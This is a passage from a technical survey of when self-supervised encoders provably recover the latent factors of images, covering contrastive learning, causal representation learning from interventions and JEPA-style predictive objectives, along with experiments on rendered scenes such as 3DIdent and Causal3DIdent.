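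The proof assumes that content and the altered style are independent. This fails in Causal3DIdent, where an animal's class influences its hue, unless augmentation replaces the hue with a completely random one. Ordinary colour distortion starts from the existing hue, so traces of the class remain. Eastwood and colleagues call the setting where style depends on content and is only partly overridden "arguably the most realistic setting", and consider recovery of the style factors infeasible there. They conjecture that the encoder would instead recover the noise in each style factor, which is the part that content doesn't determine.

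### Individual causes and their graph

Causal representation learning from interventions has a more ambitious goal: to recover each latent variable separately, up to an invertible function of each, along with the graph of which variables cause which. *Nonparametric Identifiability of Causal Representations from Unknown Interventions* (von Kügelgen, Besserve and colleagues, 2023) shows why a single collection of images isn't enough. Even when the variables are observed directly, their joint distribution often doesn't determine the direction of an arrow. Recovering the graph is harder still when the variables are hidden, because other variables can describe the same images. For example, one could replace each hare's hue with its difference from the average of the ground's and the spotlight's hues. This description is just as complete, but its variables are independent and its graph has no arrows.

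Their method uses several datasets, or environments, that share the mixing function and the causal model. In each one, an intervention has changed the distribution of a single variable, and the researcher doesn't need to know which one. The interventions must be *perfect*, meaning that the variable no longer depends on its causes.

Comparing densities between environments then isolates variables. Let $v_1$ be the ground's hue and $v_2$ the hare's, which depends on it. If the first intervention changes only the distribution of $v_1$ from $p_1$ to $\tilde{p}_1$, the density of an image $x$ changes by the ratio

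$$\frac{p^{(1)}(x)}{p^{(0)}(x)} = \frac{\tilde{p}_1(v_1)}{p_1(v_1)}.$$

All terms involving the renderer or the hare's hue, $v_2$, cancel in the ratio, so it depends only on the ground's hue, $v_1$, even across very different scenes. If the ratio always rises or always falls as $v_1$ increases, it determines $v_1$ up to a monotonic transformation. An intervention on $v_2$ gives the ratio $\tilde{p}_2(v_2)/p_2(v_2 \mid v_1)$, which still depends on both hues. A second perfect intervention on $v_2$ removes the dependence on $v_1$, because $v_1$ cancels in the ratio between the two intervened densities.

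Von Kügelgen and colleagues prove that two different perfect interventions on each variable are enough to recover any number of variables, if one knows which two datasets come from interventions on the same variable. Meeting this condition for the ten continuous factors of Causal3DIdent would take at least twenty datasets. With only two variables, the original data and one intervention on each are enough, provided the mechanisms are not finely tuned to each other. In simulations of this two-variable case, models with the correct graph and intervention targets recovered both variables with an MCC close to 1, and models with a wrong graph or wrong targets did not.

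The two approaches need different data. Augmentation supplies matched views of the same scene with one thing changed, but only for factors that an image operation can alter. Real-world experiments rarely produce such views. Interventional datasets contain no matched images, so they could come from repeated experiments under different conditions. Colour distortion can't replace interventional data because it leaves the hare's hue partly dependent on its causes, and imperfect interventions are generally not enough for full recovery.

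The scale of each variable remains unknown, but we can recover how strongly the ground influences the hare's hue if we measure that influence by how much removing the arrow between them would change the joint distribution.

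## Proofs for predictive objectives and for assumptions that hold only roughly

Joint-embedding predictive architectures need neither negatives nor interventional datasets, but until recently they had no comparable theorems. Most of them prevent collapse indirectly, for example by blocking the training signal in one branch. This leaves the distribution of the representations unspecified, so there is little to base a proof on. LeJEPA, which Randall Balestriero and Yann LeCun introduced in 2025, trains the representations to follow a standard Gaussian distribution across the whole dataset. In *When Does LeJEPA Learn a World Model?*, Klindt, LeCun and Balestriero (2026) prove that if the latent factors are also Gaussian, an optimal LeJEPA encoder recovers them up to a rotation or reflection.

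### A Gaussian target

LeJEPA's loss has two terms. One is the squared distance between the representations of two related views, such as two augmentations of an image or two frames of a video. The other, SIGReg (Sketched Isotropic Gaussian Regularization), measures how far the distribution of representations is from a Gaussian with mean 0 and variance 1 in every direction. A collapsed encoder, which maps every input to the same point, does badly on this term because its representations have no variance. LeJEPA has no separate prediction network, although JEPA stands for "joint-embedding predictive architecture".

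For the theorem, Klindt and colleagues assume that the Gaussian constraint holds exactly, so training solves

$$\min_h \; \mathbb{E}\,\|h(z') - h(z)\|^2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad h(z) \sim \mathcal{N}(0, I_N).$$

Here $z$ and $z'$ are the factors of the two views, $N$ is the number of factors and also of components, and $h = g \circ f$ as before. The factors are independent standard Gaussians, and those of the second view are

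$$z' = \rho z + \sqrt{1-\rho^2}\;\eta,$$

where $\eta$ is fresh Gaussian noise and $\rho$ lies between 0 and 1. If $\rho = 0.9$ and a hue is 1 in the first view, its expected value in the second is 0.9, with a standard deviation of 0.44. The pull towards 0 exactly offsets the added noise, so both views have the same distribution.

Because the constraint fixes the variance of every component at 1, minimising the distance is the same as maximising the correlation between the two views, component by component. A component can be any function of the factors. Klindt and colleagues write it as a sum of Hermite polynomials, which are uncorrelated with each other when their inputs are Gaussian. For one factor, the first three are proportional to $z$, $z^2-1$ and $z^3-3z$. A polynomial of degree $k$ has a correlation of exactly $\rho^k$ between the views. If $w_k$ is the share of a component's variance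 that comes from degree $k$, the component's correlation is

$$w_1\rho + w_2\rho^2 + w_3\rho^3 + \dots \;\le\; \rho.$$

With $\rho = 0.9$, a linear component has a correlation of 0.9, a purely quadratic one has 0.81, and one with a tenth of its variance in the quadratic part has 0.891. Any curvature lowers the correlation, so every component of an optimal encoder is linear. The components also have variance 1 and are uncorrelated with each other, so $h(z) = Qz$ with $Q$ orthogonal.

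The twist that prevents recovery from single images also satisfies the Gaussian constraint, but the alignment term rules it out because the twist is not linear.

### Near the optimum

The same argument limits how far an imperfect encoder can stray. Moving one unit of variance from the linear part to a higher degree raises the loss by at least $2(\rho - \rho^2)$. If the loss exceeds its minimum by $\delta$, the nonlinear part therefore has a variance of at most $D = \delta / (2\rho(1-\rho))$. If the covariance matrix of the representation also differs from the identity by $\varepsilon$, then some orthogonal $Q$ satisfies

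$$\mathbb{E}\,\|h(z) - Qz\|^2 \le D + (\varepsilon + D)^2.$$

For $\rho = 0.9$, $\delta = 0.01$ and $\varepsilon = 0.05$, the bound is 0.067, or about 3% of the total variance of two factors. With $\rho = 0.99$ it rises to 0.81, because linear and curved encoders have almost the same loss when the views are nearly identical. The bound does not cover how many images or training steps it takes to reach a given $\delta$.

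Klindt and colleagues tested the theorem with up to 4,096 artificial factors and an encoder whose architecture matched the mixing function. LeJEPA kept a linear $R^2$ above 0.999 up to 2,048 factors, as did VICReg, a non-contrastive method that constrains only variances and correlations. At 4,096 factors, LeJEPA needed a larger batch to reach that score. InfoNCE with a fixed kernel width scored between 0.57 and 0.73 with 64 or more factors, slightly worse than a linear regression on the raw observations. Because the encoder's architecture matched the mixing function, the experiment tests the loss and its optimisation. An ordinary image encoder would not have this advantage.

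### Factors that are not Gaussian

If the factors are not Gaussian, no linear encoder can satisfy LeJEPA's constraint exactly, because a rotation of non-Gaussian factors isn't Gaussian either. Klindt and colleagues prove that even when the constraint requires only unit variance and zero correlation, only Gaussian factors guarantee linear recovery among worlds with independent factors, additive noise and the same distribution in both views. For other distributions, the most predictable function of a factor still always rises or always falls as the factor increases, but not in a straight line.

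In a simulated robot arm with two joints, recovery was worse when the assumptions failed. When Klindt and colleagues drew the joint angles from the Gaussian model with $\rho = 0.99$, an encoder trained on images of the arm recovered them with an $R^2$ of 0.95. They then used pairs of frames from an arm carrying out a task. With adjacent frames, the $R^2$ was 0.71 for one joint and about 0 for the other. With frames eight steps apart, it was 0.80 and 0.78. The angles, in turn, never explained more than half of the variance of the representation. These trajectories break several assumptions at once, including equal $\rho$ for both joints, so the drop isn't due to non-Gaussian angles alone. In a separate test that varied only the shape of the distribution, recovery was best for the Gaussian.

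On photographs, Klindt and colleagues could test only a consequence of the theorem, that linear classifiers should be able to predict annotated factors from the representation. Mean balanced accuracy across nine factors was 67.7% with LeJEPA, 58.9% with DINO (another self-supervised method, trained on the same images) and 55.5% with raw pixels.

### From a rotation to separate factors

A representation of the form $Qz$ usually still mixes the factors, and the mixing can't be detected from its distribution because a standard Gaussian stays the same when rotated. *DSReg* (Zheng, Klindt and colleagues, 2026) proposes a method of the same name that instead uses how the pixels depend on the representation.

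The *dependency footprint* of a factor is the set of pixels it affects in at least some scenes. Suppose an object that never moves covers 100 pixels, the ground covers the other 900, and each has a hue that affects only its own pixels. The two footprints add up to 1,000 pixels. A 45-degree rotation of the two hues produces two components that each change both hues, so each affects all 1,000 pixels and the total is 2,000. Zheng and colleagues prove that the rotation with the lowest total recovers every factor up to order and sign.

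The proof needs linear recovery, which LeJEPA provides, and two further assumptions. *Structural Diversity* requires that no two factors have the same footprint, though footprints may overlap or be nested. For example, if a lamp affects all 1,000 pixels and an object's hue affects 100, their footprints total 1,100 pixels, and the rotation again raises the total to 2,000. The second assumption rules out pixels where the effects of several factors cancel in the same proportions in every scene.

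Structural Diversity is a strong condition when objects can move. If a hare can appear anywhere in the frame, its position, rotation and hue can each affect every pixel, so the theorem doesn't separate them if the observed variables are pixels.

The practical method may still do so, because it measures effects locally. It picks sample points in the representation space, fits a linear regression near each point to predict pixels from the representation, and chooses the rotation with the smallest sum of absolute regression weights. This sum depends on the size of the effects, while the theorem is only about how many there are. Although the regressions predict pixels, the method doesn't train a decoder.

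Starting from image encoders trained from scratch, DSReg separated the factors as well as a rotation fitted to the true factors did. Rotations fitted using only the representations left the factors mixed. When Zheng and colleagues gave two factors identical footprints, DSReg recovered them jointly but could not separate them. All the tests used simulated or rendered data.

### Using actions

*I Act Therefore I Am* (Liu, Huang and Shi, 2026) instead uses recorded actions to separate the factors. Its model, A-JEPA, predicts the next representation from the current one and the action taken in between, such as a motor command. The theoretical loss combines prediction error with an entropy term, weighted by $\lambda$, to prevent collapse.

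To see why actions help, suppose the new values of two factors $u$ and $v$ scatter around their predictions with independent Gaussian noise. If both variances are equal, the noise in the mixed components $(u-v)/\sqrt{2}$ and $(u+v)/\sqrt{2}$ is also uncorrelated, so they fit as well as $u$ and $v$. If an action gives $u$ a variance of 4 and $v$ a variance of 1, the noise in the mixed components has a covariance of $(4-1)/2 = 1.5$, so a model that treats them as independent fits worse. Rescaling $u$ before mixing could make the variances equal for one action, but not also for a second action with a different ratio of variances.

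To exclude nonlinear mixtures as well, the theorem requires $2d+1$ sufficiently different actions for $d$ factors, or 21 for the ten continuous factors of the hare scene. It also requires a smooth, invertible mixing function and independent noise in each factor. "Sufficiently different" has an exact meaning. For every factor, take the first and second derivatives of the log-probability of its new value $s_i$. With Gaussian noise they are

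$$-\frac{s_i - \mu_i(a)}{\sigma_i^2(a)} \quad\text{and}\quad -\frac{1}{\sigma_i^2(a)},$$

where the action $a$ may influence both the mean $\mu_i$ and the variance $\sigma_i^2$. Each action thus gives a list of $2d$ numbers. After subtracting the list of one reference action, the other $2d$ lists must be linearly independent. If actions change only the means, the second derivatives never vary. If they change only the variances, both derivatives of a factor always change in the same proportion. Actions must therefore influence both. Under these conditions, the optimal encoder recovers each factor up to order and a curve of its own.

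These actions don't have to cut a factor off from its causes, unlike the perfect interventions that von Kügelgen and colleagues use to recover a causal graph. But the data must consist of consecutive observations with a record of the actions, which a collection of photographs doesn't provide.

In simulations, the MCC rose from 0.86 with five actions to 0.96 with fifty, and it fell when actions changed only the means or only the variances. Recovery also depended heavily on $\alpha$, the weight the practical loss gives to prediction; a contrastive estimate of entropy gets the remaining $1-\alpha$. The MCC was low for $\alpha$ below 0.50 and peaked near 0.51. The theorem assumes $\lambda > 1$, which on a simple reading corresponds to $\alpha$ below 0.50, so it doesn't explain why the practical loss works best with $\alpha$ near 0.51.

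Liu and colleagues also report a model whose representation contained nearly all the information about the state but mixed the state variables together. In one visual control task, a nonlinear regression recovered the state from the representation of PLDM, a competing JEPA-style model, with an $R^2$ of 0.989, but PLDM's MCC was only 0.485. A-JEPA had a higher MCC than both competitors in all four control tasks.

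Liu and colleagues also trained A-JEPA on videos of three kinds of robot and tested it on two others. Its predictions kept an $R^2$ above 0.90 over 20 steps, while the competitors' predictions deteriorated much more. But each model predicts its own representation, so a model can score well by learning a representation that is easy to predict. The test also did not measure whether A-JEPA had recovered the robots' true factors.

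### Matching distributions

Linear recovery does not always require Gaussian factors. Mikulasch and Zenke (2026), in *Understanding Self-Supervised Learning via Latent Distribution Matching*, prove it for a different objective that constrains only the prediction errors. They describe self-supervised learning as fitting the encoder's outputs to an assumed distribution $P$. Training maximises

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\log P(\hat{z}, \hat{z}')\right] + H(\hat{z}, \hat{z}'),$$

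where $\hat{z}$ and $\hat{z}'$ are the representations of two related observations. The first term rewards pairs that are likely under $P$, and the second is their joint entropy. The sum reaches its maximum when the representations follow $P$.

On this account, existing methods differ in how they choose $P$ and estimate entropy. SimCLR assumes a von Mises–Fisher distribution and estimates entropy from the similarity between an image and its negatives. VICReg assumes Gaussian differences between views and uses the covariance matrix. BYOL and SimSiam approximately maximise conditional entropy, which measures how much one representation still varies once the other is known. Von Kügelgen and colleagues had left open the role of entropy in these two methods.

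The theorem applies to sequences in which the next state equals a prediction from the past plus Gaussian noise of constant covariance. The prediction may be any nonlinear function of the past. If the encoder is invertible on the data manifold and the predictions cover the whole latent space, an optimal encoder recovers the factors up to an affine map, because a nonlinear change of coordinates would make the prediction errors non-Gaussian somewhere in that space.

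This is compatible with the uniqueness result for LeJEPA, which applies to encoders that minimise the distance between two views under a covariance constraint. Mikulasch and Zenke also train a predictor and match the full distribution of its errors, so they need Gaussian noise but do not restrict the overall distribution of the factors. In a simulation with nonlinear dynamics, their method recovered the position of a moving dot with a linear $R^2$ of 0.94. A version that blocked the training signal, as many JEPAs do, recovered the system only approximately.

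### Signal and nuisance

Video frames also contain variation unrelated to the past, such as sensor noise. *Predictive Self-Supervised Learning Provably Identifies Stochastic Signals Under Nuisance* (Mikulasch and Zenke, 2026) divides the latent variables into a *signal* $s$ and a *nuisance* $n$. The nuisance is private to each observation, meaning that once the current signal is known, earlier frames provide no further information about the nuisance. The content theorem of von Kügelgen and colleagues also allows private variation, but it requires the shared part to be identical in both views, whereas Mikulasch and Zenke allow the signal to change at random.

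Training can separate the nuisance from the random changes in the signal, even though both are unpredictable. Suppose a model predicts the hare at position 0.45, but it is at 0.47. The difference of 0.02 was unpredictable, but the encoder can't remove it without blurring the position, which is related to the position in the previous frame. Sensor noise has no such relation, so the encoder can leave it out without losing predictive information.

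The theorem assumes that training reaches an optimum where the representation retains all predictive information and the learned distribution matches the true one. If the signal has Gaussian noise and its predictions vary in every direction, then $s = A\hat{z} + b$ for some matrix $A$ and vector $b$. A linear map can then recover the signal from the representation, but spare components of the representation may encode nuisance, just as they encode style in the setting of von Kügelgen and colleagues.

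To test the theorem, Mikulasch and Zenke built pairs of images from Causal3DIdent in which some factors carried over with noise and the rest changed at random. When the object's position, rotation and hue carried over, their most reliable version recovered all seven numbers with a linear $R^2$ between 0.92 and 0.98. When the ground's hue and the spotlight's hue and position carried over, the scores were between 0.94 and 0.97, but the representation also kept some information about the factors that changed at random, including one coordinate of the object's position ($R^2$ 0.64). The results depended on how entropy was estimated. With a nearest-neighbour estimate, the $R^2$ for one rotation angle averaged only 0.24, and runs occasionally failed.

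Reconstructing pixels made recovery worse in another experiment, which used a simulated one-legged robot with randomly changing colours and background noise. After predictive training, a linear map could recover the robot's state from the representations. With an added image decoder, the representations encoded some of the irrelevant variation, and a linear map could no longer recover the state. However, Mikulasch and Zenke used a simple decoder, and a more flexible one might do better.

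### Theorems with no approximate version

The error bound for LeJEPA holds under imperfect training, but only if the world is exactly Gaussian. In *Robustness of Nonlinear Representation Learning*, Buchholz and Schölkopf (2024) examine what happens when such an assumption about the world is slightly wrong, and find that some identifiability theorems have no useful approximate version.

Under one such theorem, if the factors are Gaussian and the mixing function is piecewise linear (made of flat pieces joined at their edges), the distribution of the data determines the factors up to a linear map. But piecewise linear functions can approximate any continuous function as closely as one likes, including the twist. If $f$ approximates the twist with many tiny pieces, the data have almost the same distribution as the untwisted factors. The theorem still holds, but using it would require detecting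 the edges between the pieces. Theorems about polynomial mixing have the same weakness.

Buchholz and Schölkopf showed the problem with a variational autoencoder, a network that learns to encode data and reconstruct it. They started it at the correct solution, with $f$ as the decoder and its inverse as the encoder. Training moved it from there to a plain rotation of the data.

They do prove an approximate result under a different assumption, *local isometry*. A local isometry preserves small distances, so small steps of equal length in the factors change the image by equal amounts, whatever their direction or starting point. The twist is far from a local isometry. If it turns each point by an angle of $\pi$ times its radius, two points near radius 1 that are 0.1 apart along a radius end up about 0.33 apart.

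Joseph Liouville showed in the nineteenth century that a local isometry between spaces of the same dimension must be a rotation or reflection plus a shift. A more recent result from the theory of elastic materials extends this to maps that are nearly isometric. If a map acts almost like a rotation near every point, even if the rotation differs from point to point, then the whole map is close to a single rotation.

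Buchholz and Schölkopf use this to recover the factors in two steps. Among all models that reproduce the distribution of the data, they choose the one closest to a local isometry, which recovers the factors up to a nearly linear map. Linear independent component analysis (ICA) then finds the separate factors, if these are independent and non-Gaussian. The result satisfies

$$\text{MCC} \ge 1 - C\,\Theta^2,$$

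where $\Theta$ measures the average departure of the true mixing function from a local isometry. Halving the departure reduces the permitted error to a quarter. The constant $C$ depends on the distribution of the factors and has no stated value, so the theorem shows how the error shrinks but not how large it is for a given renderer. The search for the most isometric model is also difficult in practice. And because ICA needs non-Gaussian factors, the method excludes the very case in which LeJEPA's theorem applies.

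Whether a renderer is nearly isometric depends on the scene. *Statistical and Structural Identifiability in Representation Learning* (Nelson, Fumero and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a white square sliding across a black background. A small step changes the same number of pixels wherever the square is, so the renderer preserves small distances up to a constant. If the square's size also varies, the same step changes more pixels when the square is larger, and the renderer is no longer an isometry. Perspective has a similar effect on the hare, because a sideways step changes more pixels when the hare is near the camera.

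### The same representation or the right one

Nelson and colleagues distinguish two properties that earlier work often treated as one. A model is *statistically identifiable* if every optimal solution gives the same representation, up to a stated class of transformations. It is *structurally identifiable* if that representation also matches the true factors. Both definitions allow an error of up to $\epsilon$. Structural identifiability implies statistical identifiability, but agreement between training runs doesn't show that any of them is correct. For example, the runs can agree perfectly even if colour distortion makes every one of them discard the hare's hue.

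Statistical identifiability requires much weaker assumptions, and Nelson and colleagues prove it without assuming anything about how factors generate images. Their theorem covers networks whose final output is the same for every optimal solution, such as an autoencoder that reconstructs its input. The representation in a middle layer is then the same up to a rotation, reflection and shift, with an error of at most

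$$\epsilon = c\,\sqrt{2L + L^2}\;\Delta,$$

where $c$ and $\Delta$ do not depend on the network. The decoder may stretch or shrink small distances by a factor of at most $1+L$. Even $L = 0.01$ gives a square root of 0.14, so the guarantee is tight only for decoders that are very close to isometric. The condition is hard to check in large networks, and it does not limit how the encoder reacts to perturbations that lead off the data manifold.

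Structural identifiability also requires perfect reconstruction, a true mixing function that is itself nearly isometric, and independent, non-Gaussian factors. Under these conditions, ICA on the representation approximately recovers each factor, up to order and sign.

The experiments support the statistical claim more strongly than the structural one. Masked autoencoders learn to reconstruct hidden parts of an image. For pairs of them trained separately, ICA removed nearly 60% as much of the mismatch as the best rotation fitted to both networks. To test structural recovery, Nelson and colleagues applied ICA to ordinary autoencoders on four image datasets with known factors. Average modularity, which measures how far each component encodes only one factor, rose from 0.39 to 0.65. But on MPI3D, the only one of the four made from photographs of a real scene, it barely rose, from 0.42 to 0.44.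 These are best-case figures, because they used the true factors to select the models.

ICA also helped slightly under a real distribution shift. Nelson and colleagues applied it to OpenPhenom, a masked autoencoder for microscope images of cells, then trained classifiers to detect whether a gene had been altered and tested them on laboratory plates not used in training. Across six genes, ICA raised the area under the ROC curve (0.5 is chance, 1 is perfect) by 0.004 to 0.025 compared with whitening alone, which removes correlations and equalises variances. The classifiers used decision trees, which split the data on one component at a time, so they can benefit from a better choice of axes even if those axes are not the true biological factors.

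## Experiments on rendered images with known causes

The true factors behind a rendered scene are known, unlike those behind a microscope image. On the teapot images of 3DIdent, an encoder recovered nearly all the variation in the factors when its training pairs came from small changes to the factors themselves, but less than half when the pairs came from ordinary image augmentations.

### A teapot with ten factors

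Zimmermann and colleagues used the 3D program Blender to render 3DIdent, which contains 250,000 images of the Utah teapot, a standard object in computer graphics, and 25,000 more for testing. The ten factors are the same position, rotation, hue and lighting variables as in the hare scene, but each varies independently and uniformly over its range. The images are 224 by 224 pixels, while earlier datasets such as 3D Shapes had 64-by-64 images and took their factor values from a coarse grid.

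Two choices keep the renderer invertible. The teapot looks different from every angle, so its rotation is visible, and its colour is more saturated than the ground's, so it never blends completely into the ground.

To create image pairs that fit the theorems, Zimmermann and colleagues draw the partner's factors from a chosen noise distribution around the anchor's factors, then use the existing image whose factors are closest to those drawn. The encoder is a ResNet-18, a common convolutional network. The scores below are percentages on the test images.

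| Difference between partners | Space of the encoder's output | Noise the loss assumes | $R^2$ (linear) | MCC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian noise | Box | Gaussian | 96.7 | 98.3 |
| Laplace noise | Box | Gaussian | 96.9 | 98.4 |
| Gaussian noise | Unbounded | Gaussian | 96.4 | 54.9 |
| Gaussian noise | Sphere | von Mises–Fisher | 65.7 | 42.4 |
| Image augmentations | Sphere | von Mises–Fisher | 45.5 | 46.3 |
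| Trained on the true factors | Unbounded | none | 98.7 | 99.3 |

Only the top row meets all the assumptions for linear recovery, and its score is within two points of the supervised encoder's. A linear regression scores 5% on the raw pixels and about 67% on the observations in the earlier test with ten artificial factors, so the renderer is much harder to undo than that test's random network. Memorisation contributes little, because the same encoder scores only about one point higher on its training images.

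The MCC in the top row is higher than the theory guarantees, since the theorem about individual factors excludes Gaussian noise. Zimmermann and colleagues think the box is probably the reason. If two factors fill a square, a representation that rotates it by 45 degrees no longer fits in a box of the same size, because the corners stick out. This may not be the whole explanation, since the output box's size is trainable and a larger box could hold the rotated square. Without a box, the encoder still recovers the factors linearly but mixes them, and the MCC drops to 54.9%.

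The results on the sphere matter more in practice, because most contrastive methods use a sphere. A box doesn't fit onto a sphere without distortion, and $R^2$ falls to 65.7% even when the pairs come from small changes to the factors. With random crops and colour distortion, it falls to 45.5%. Zimmermann and colleagues attribute this further drop to a larger mismatch between the differences that augmentations create and those the loss assumes. For a factor that varies uniformly, an $R^2$ of 96.7% corresponds to a typical error of 5% of its range, and 45.5% to an error of 21%. Always guessing the average gives an error of 29%.

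Assumptions about noise also affected the results on KITTI Masks, a set of pedestrian silhouettes from street videos with known position and size. Usually only a few of these factors change much between nearby frames, and Laplace noise describes this pattern better than Gaussian noise. With frames 0.05 seconds apart and an unbounded output, the MCC was 77.1% for a loss that assumed Laplace noise and 58.3% for one that assumed Gaussian noise. With frames 0.15 seconds apart, the scores were 79.4% and 60.2%.

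### Seven objects and a causal graph

Von Kügelgen and colleagues built Causal3DIdent with seven object classes: teapot, hare, dragon, cow, armadillo, horse and head. The class, the ground's hue and the spotlight's hue and position are independent. The object's hue, rotation and position follow bell curves cut off at −1 and 1, with a standard deviation of 0.5 and centres that depend on other factors.

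Dragons follow the opposite colour rule to hares and stand out from their surroundings. The other classes have fixed central hues, for example 0.7 for armadillos and −0.7 for horses. Each rotation angle is centred on 0.35 or −0.35, and each class has a different combination. Two of the three position coordinates depend on the class and the spotlight. When the spotlight is at one end of its half-circle, hares, dragons and horses tend towards one side of the scene, and cows, armadillos and heads tend towards the other.

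These dependencies make the scores harder to interpret, because a positive $R^2$ for hue may only reflect what the class implies about it.

The same effect raised the $R^2$ for style from 0.07 to 0.80 in the numerical experiment by von Kügelgen and colleagues, and one can calculate how large it should be. The experiment generated five style factors $s$ from five content factors $c$ by

$$s = a + Bc + \text{noise},$$

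with the entries of $a$ and $B$ drawn from a standard Gaussian. With the variances used, content contributes on average about five times as much variance to each style factor as the noise does. A representation that contains the content and nothing else should therefore predict style with an $R^2$ of roughly 5/6, or 0.83. The measured 0.80 is close to this, so it doesn't refute the theorem.

The score of 0.37, for factors correlated only within each block, has a different cause. Von Kügelgen and colleagues suggest that correlated content factors share some information and so need fewer outputs. In their tests, three outputs captured nearly all the content, which leaves an encoder with five outputs room for style. An encoder at an exact optimum should not store style, because the content still varies in five dimensions, but a trained encoder may gain more from storing some style than the last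 details of the content.

A similar calculation gives a baseline for Causal3DIdent. Assume that all classes are equally common and that the encoder knows the class and nothing else. For a rotation angle, the cut-off bell curves have means of about ±0.26 and a variance of 0.172. Three of the seven classes have the positive mean, which gives a variance of 0.067 between classes. The best prediction from class therefore has

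$$R^2 = \frac{0.067}{0.067 + 0.172} \approx 0.28.$$

The same method gives about 0.31 for the object's hue and 0.15 for its position (averaged over three coordinates). Class contains no information about the ground or the spotlight, so the baseline for both is 0.

### Two ways to make a second view

Von Kügelgen and colleagues compared two sources of training pairs. One source, *image augmentations*, changes the finished picture. Small crops keep between 8% and 100% of its area, and large crops keep between 80% and 100%. Both kinds of crop are resized and sometimes flipped. Colour distortion randomly changes the colours and sometimes removes them. Rotation turns the picture by a multiple of 90 degrees.

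*Latent transformations* change the scene instead. They draw new values for selected factors near the old ones, then use the rendered image whose factors most closely match the new values. This is the process the theorem describes, because both views are ordinary renderings and the other factors stay about the same.

For each kind of pair, they trained a ResNet-18 with eight outputs using InfoNCE. The class score is the accuracy of a linear classifier, and the other scores are $R^2$ from a nonlinear regression, averaged over three runs. The last row gives the baseline calculated above.

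| Difference between views | Class | Object position | Spotlight position | Object hue | Spotlight hue | Ground hue | Object rotation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Image augmentations** | | | | | | | |
| Colour distortion | 0.42 | 0.61 | 0.17 | 0.10 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.33 |
| Large crops | 0.28 | 0.09 | 0.21 | 0.87 | 0.09 | 1.00 | 0.02 |
| Small crops | 0.14 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 1.00 | 0.00 |
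| Large crops and colour distortion | 0.97 | 0.59 | 0.59 | 0.28 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.74 |
| Small crops and colour distortion | 1.00 | 0.69 | 0.93 | 0.30 | 0.00 | 0.02 | 0.56 |
| Rotation | 0.33 | 0.17 | 0.23 | 0.83 | 0.30 | 0.99 | 0.05 |
| Rotation and colour distortion | 0.59 | 0.58 | 0.21 | 0.12 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.33 |
| **Latent transformations** | | | | | | | |
| Hues | 1.00 | 0.59 | 0.91 | 0.30 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.30 |
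| Positions | 1.00 | 0.16 | 0.00 | 0.46 | 0.00 | 0.97 | 0.29 |
| Positions and hues | 1.00 | 0.22 | 0.07 | 0.32 | 0.00 | 0.02 | 0.34 |
| Rotations | 1.00 | 0.53 | 0.90 | 0.41 | 0.00 | 0.97 | 0.28 |
| Rotations and hues | 1.00 | 0.57 | 0.91 | 0.30 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.28 |
| **Class alone (calculated)** | 1.00 | 0.15 | 0 | 0.31 | 0 | 0 | 0.28 |

### Colour as a shortcut

An object's class is the same in both views, so the theorem predicts that the encoder will keep it. Every encoder trained on latent transformations kept it. With image augmentations, accuracy in predicting class was 0.42 with colour distortion alone and 0.14 with small crops alone, the latter no better than guessing among seven classes. Combining the two raised accuracy to 1.00.

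Small crops fail on their own because both crops usually show the ground in the same colour, so the ground's hue is usually enough to identify a crop's partner. The encoder learned this hue perfectly and nothing else. Large crops usually include the object too, so the encoder also learned the object's hue, but still little about its class. Researchers call such a feature a *shortcut* because it solves the training task without the information the encoder was meant to learn.

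Colour distortion removes this shortcut but leaves every pixel in place. When it is the only augmentation, the encoder can match views by where things are in the picture, and the object's position scores 0.61. Adding crops makes both colour and location unreliable for matching, so the object's shape, which distinguishes the classes, becomes useful.

In theory, shortcuts shouldn't matter, because an optimal encoder would also keep the class. Von Kügelgen and colleagues point to a mismatch between the augmentations and the model. Causal3DIdent describes each colour by a single hue, but colour distortion creates combinations that usually take three numbers to describe. The altered images therefore lie outside the data manifold and have properties that no factor in the scene describes. If some of these properties are the same in both views, the encoder may store them instead of the class.

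Some content disappeared even with latent transformations, where this explanation doesn't apply. When only hues changed, the object's rotation was content, but it scored 0.30, about what class alone provides. When only positions changed, the spotlight's hue was content, but it scored 0.00. This information must be visible in the images, because the best encoders on 3DIdent could not have averaged about 97% over ten factors without it.

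Von Kügelgen and colleagues suspect that training used too few negatives. If the class, the ground's hue and a few other factors are enough to distinguish the anchor's partner from the rest of the batch, also learning the spotlight's hue hardly lowers the loss. The theorem assumes unlimited negatives, some of which would match the anchor in everything except the spotlight's hue.

Much of the missing content was still present one layer earlier, in the layer's 100 outputs. When only hues changed, the $R^2$ there was about 0.7 for the object's rotation, and 0.88 instead of 0.15 for one of its position coordinates. This matters because SimCLR users normally discard the last layers after training and keep an earlier representation. But the problem with class remained in the earlier layer, where accuracy was 0.71 after colour distortion alone and 0.20 after small crops alone.

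Von Kügelgen and colleagues argue that the earlier layer is useful because it preserves content, and that it adds little style. Some of their scores contradict the claim about style. When only positions changed, so that position counted as style, the $R^2$ for one position coordinate was 0.01 in the last layer but 0.78 in the earlier one. A guarantee that the output contains no style therefore does not extend to the earlier layer, which is the representation people use.

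### What the augmentations change

Von Kügelgen and colleagues conclude that it can be difficult to design an image augmentation that leaves a particular factor unchanged. Turning a picture by 90 degrees, for example, changes the object's apparent position as well as its rotation. The $R^2$ for position was 0.17 after this augmentation, compared with 0.53 when only the object's own rotation changed.

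They also conclude that augmentations and latent transformations usually have similar effects on whole groups of factors. Colour distortion and direct changes to hue both remove the hues and preserve much of the object's position. Crops and direct changes to position both remove position and preserve the ground's hue. Class is an exception to this similarity, since every latent transformation preserved it.

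The most important conclusion from these experiments is that augmentations that work well for classification leave only class fully constant. Crops change position and rotation, and colour distortion changes the hues. This would explain why SimCLR's standard augmentations produce good classifiers but are a poor choice for recovering all the factors of a scene.

The scores don't support their further claim that combining small crops with colour distortion isolates class as the only content. The encoder still encoded the object's position (0.69), the spotlight's position (0.93) and the object's rotation (0.56), all far above what class alone would give. Only the hues were lost, since the score of 0.30 for the object's hue is no better than the baseline. The encoder may infer the spotlight's position and the object's rotation from the shadows and the visible side of the object, which a crop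 moves and enlarges but doesn't redraw. Disturbing a factor is therefore not enough to remove it if traces of its original value survive in both views.

Adding an augmentation can also make the encoder recover a factor it had lost. When von Kügelgen and colleagues added rotation to small crops and colour distortion, the encoder recovered the ground's hue again. They suggest this happened because each augmentation has a weaker effect when three are combined, and because crops and rotation both encourage the encoder to use the ground.

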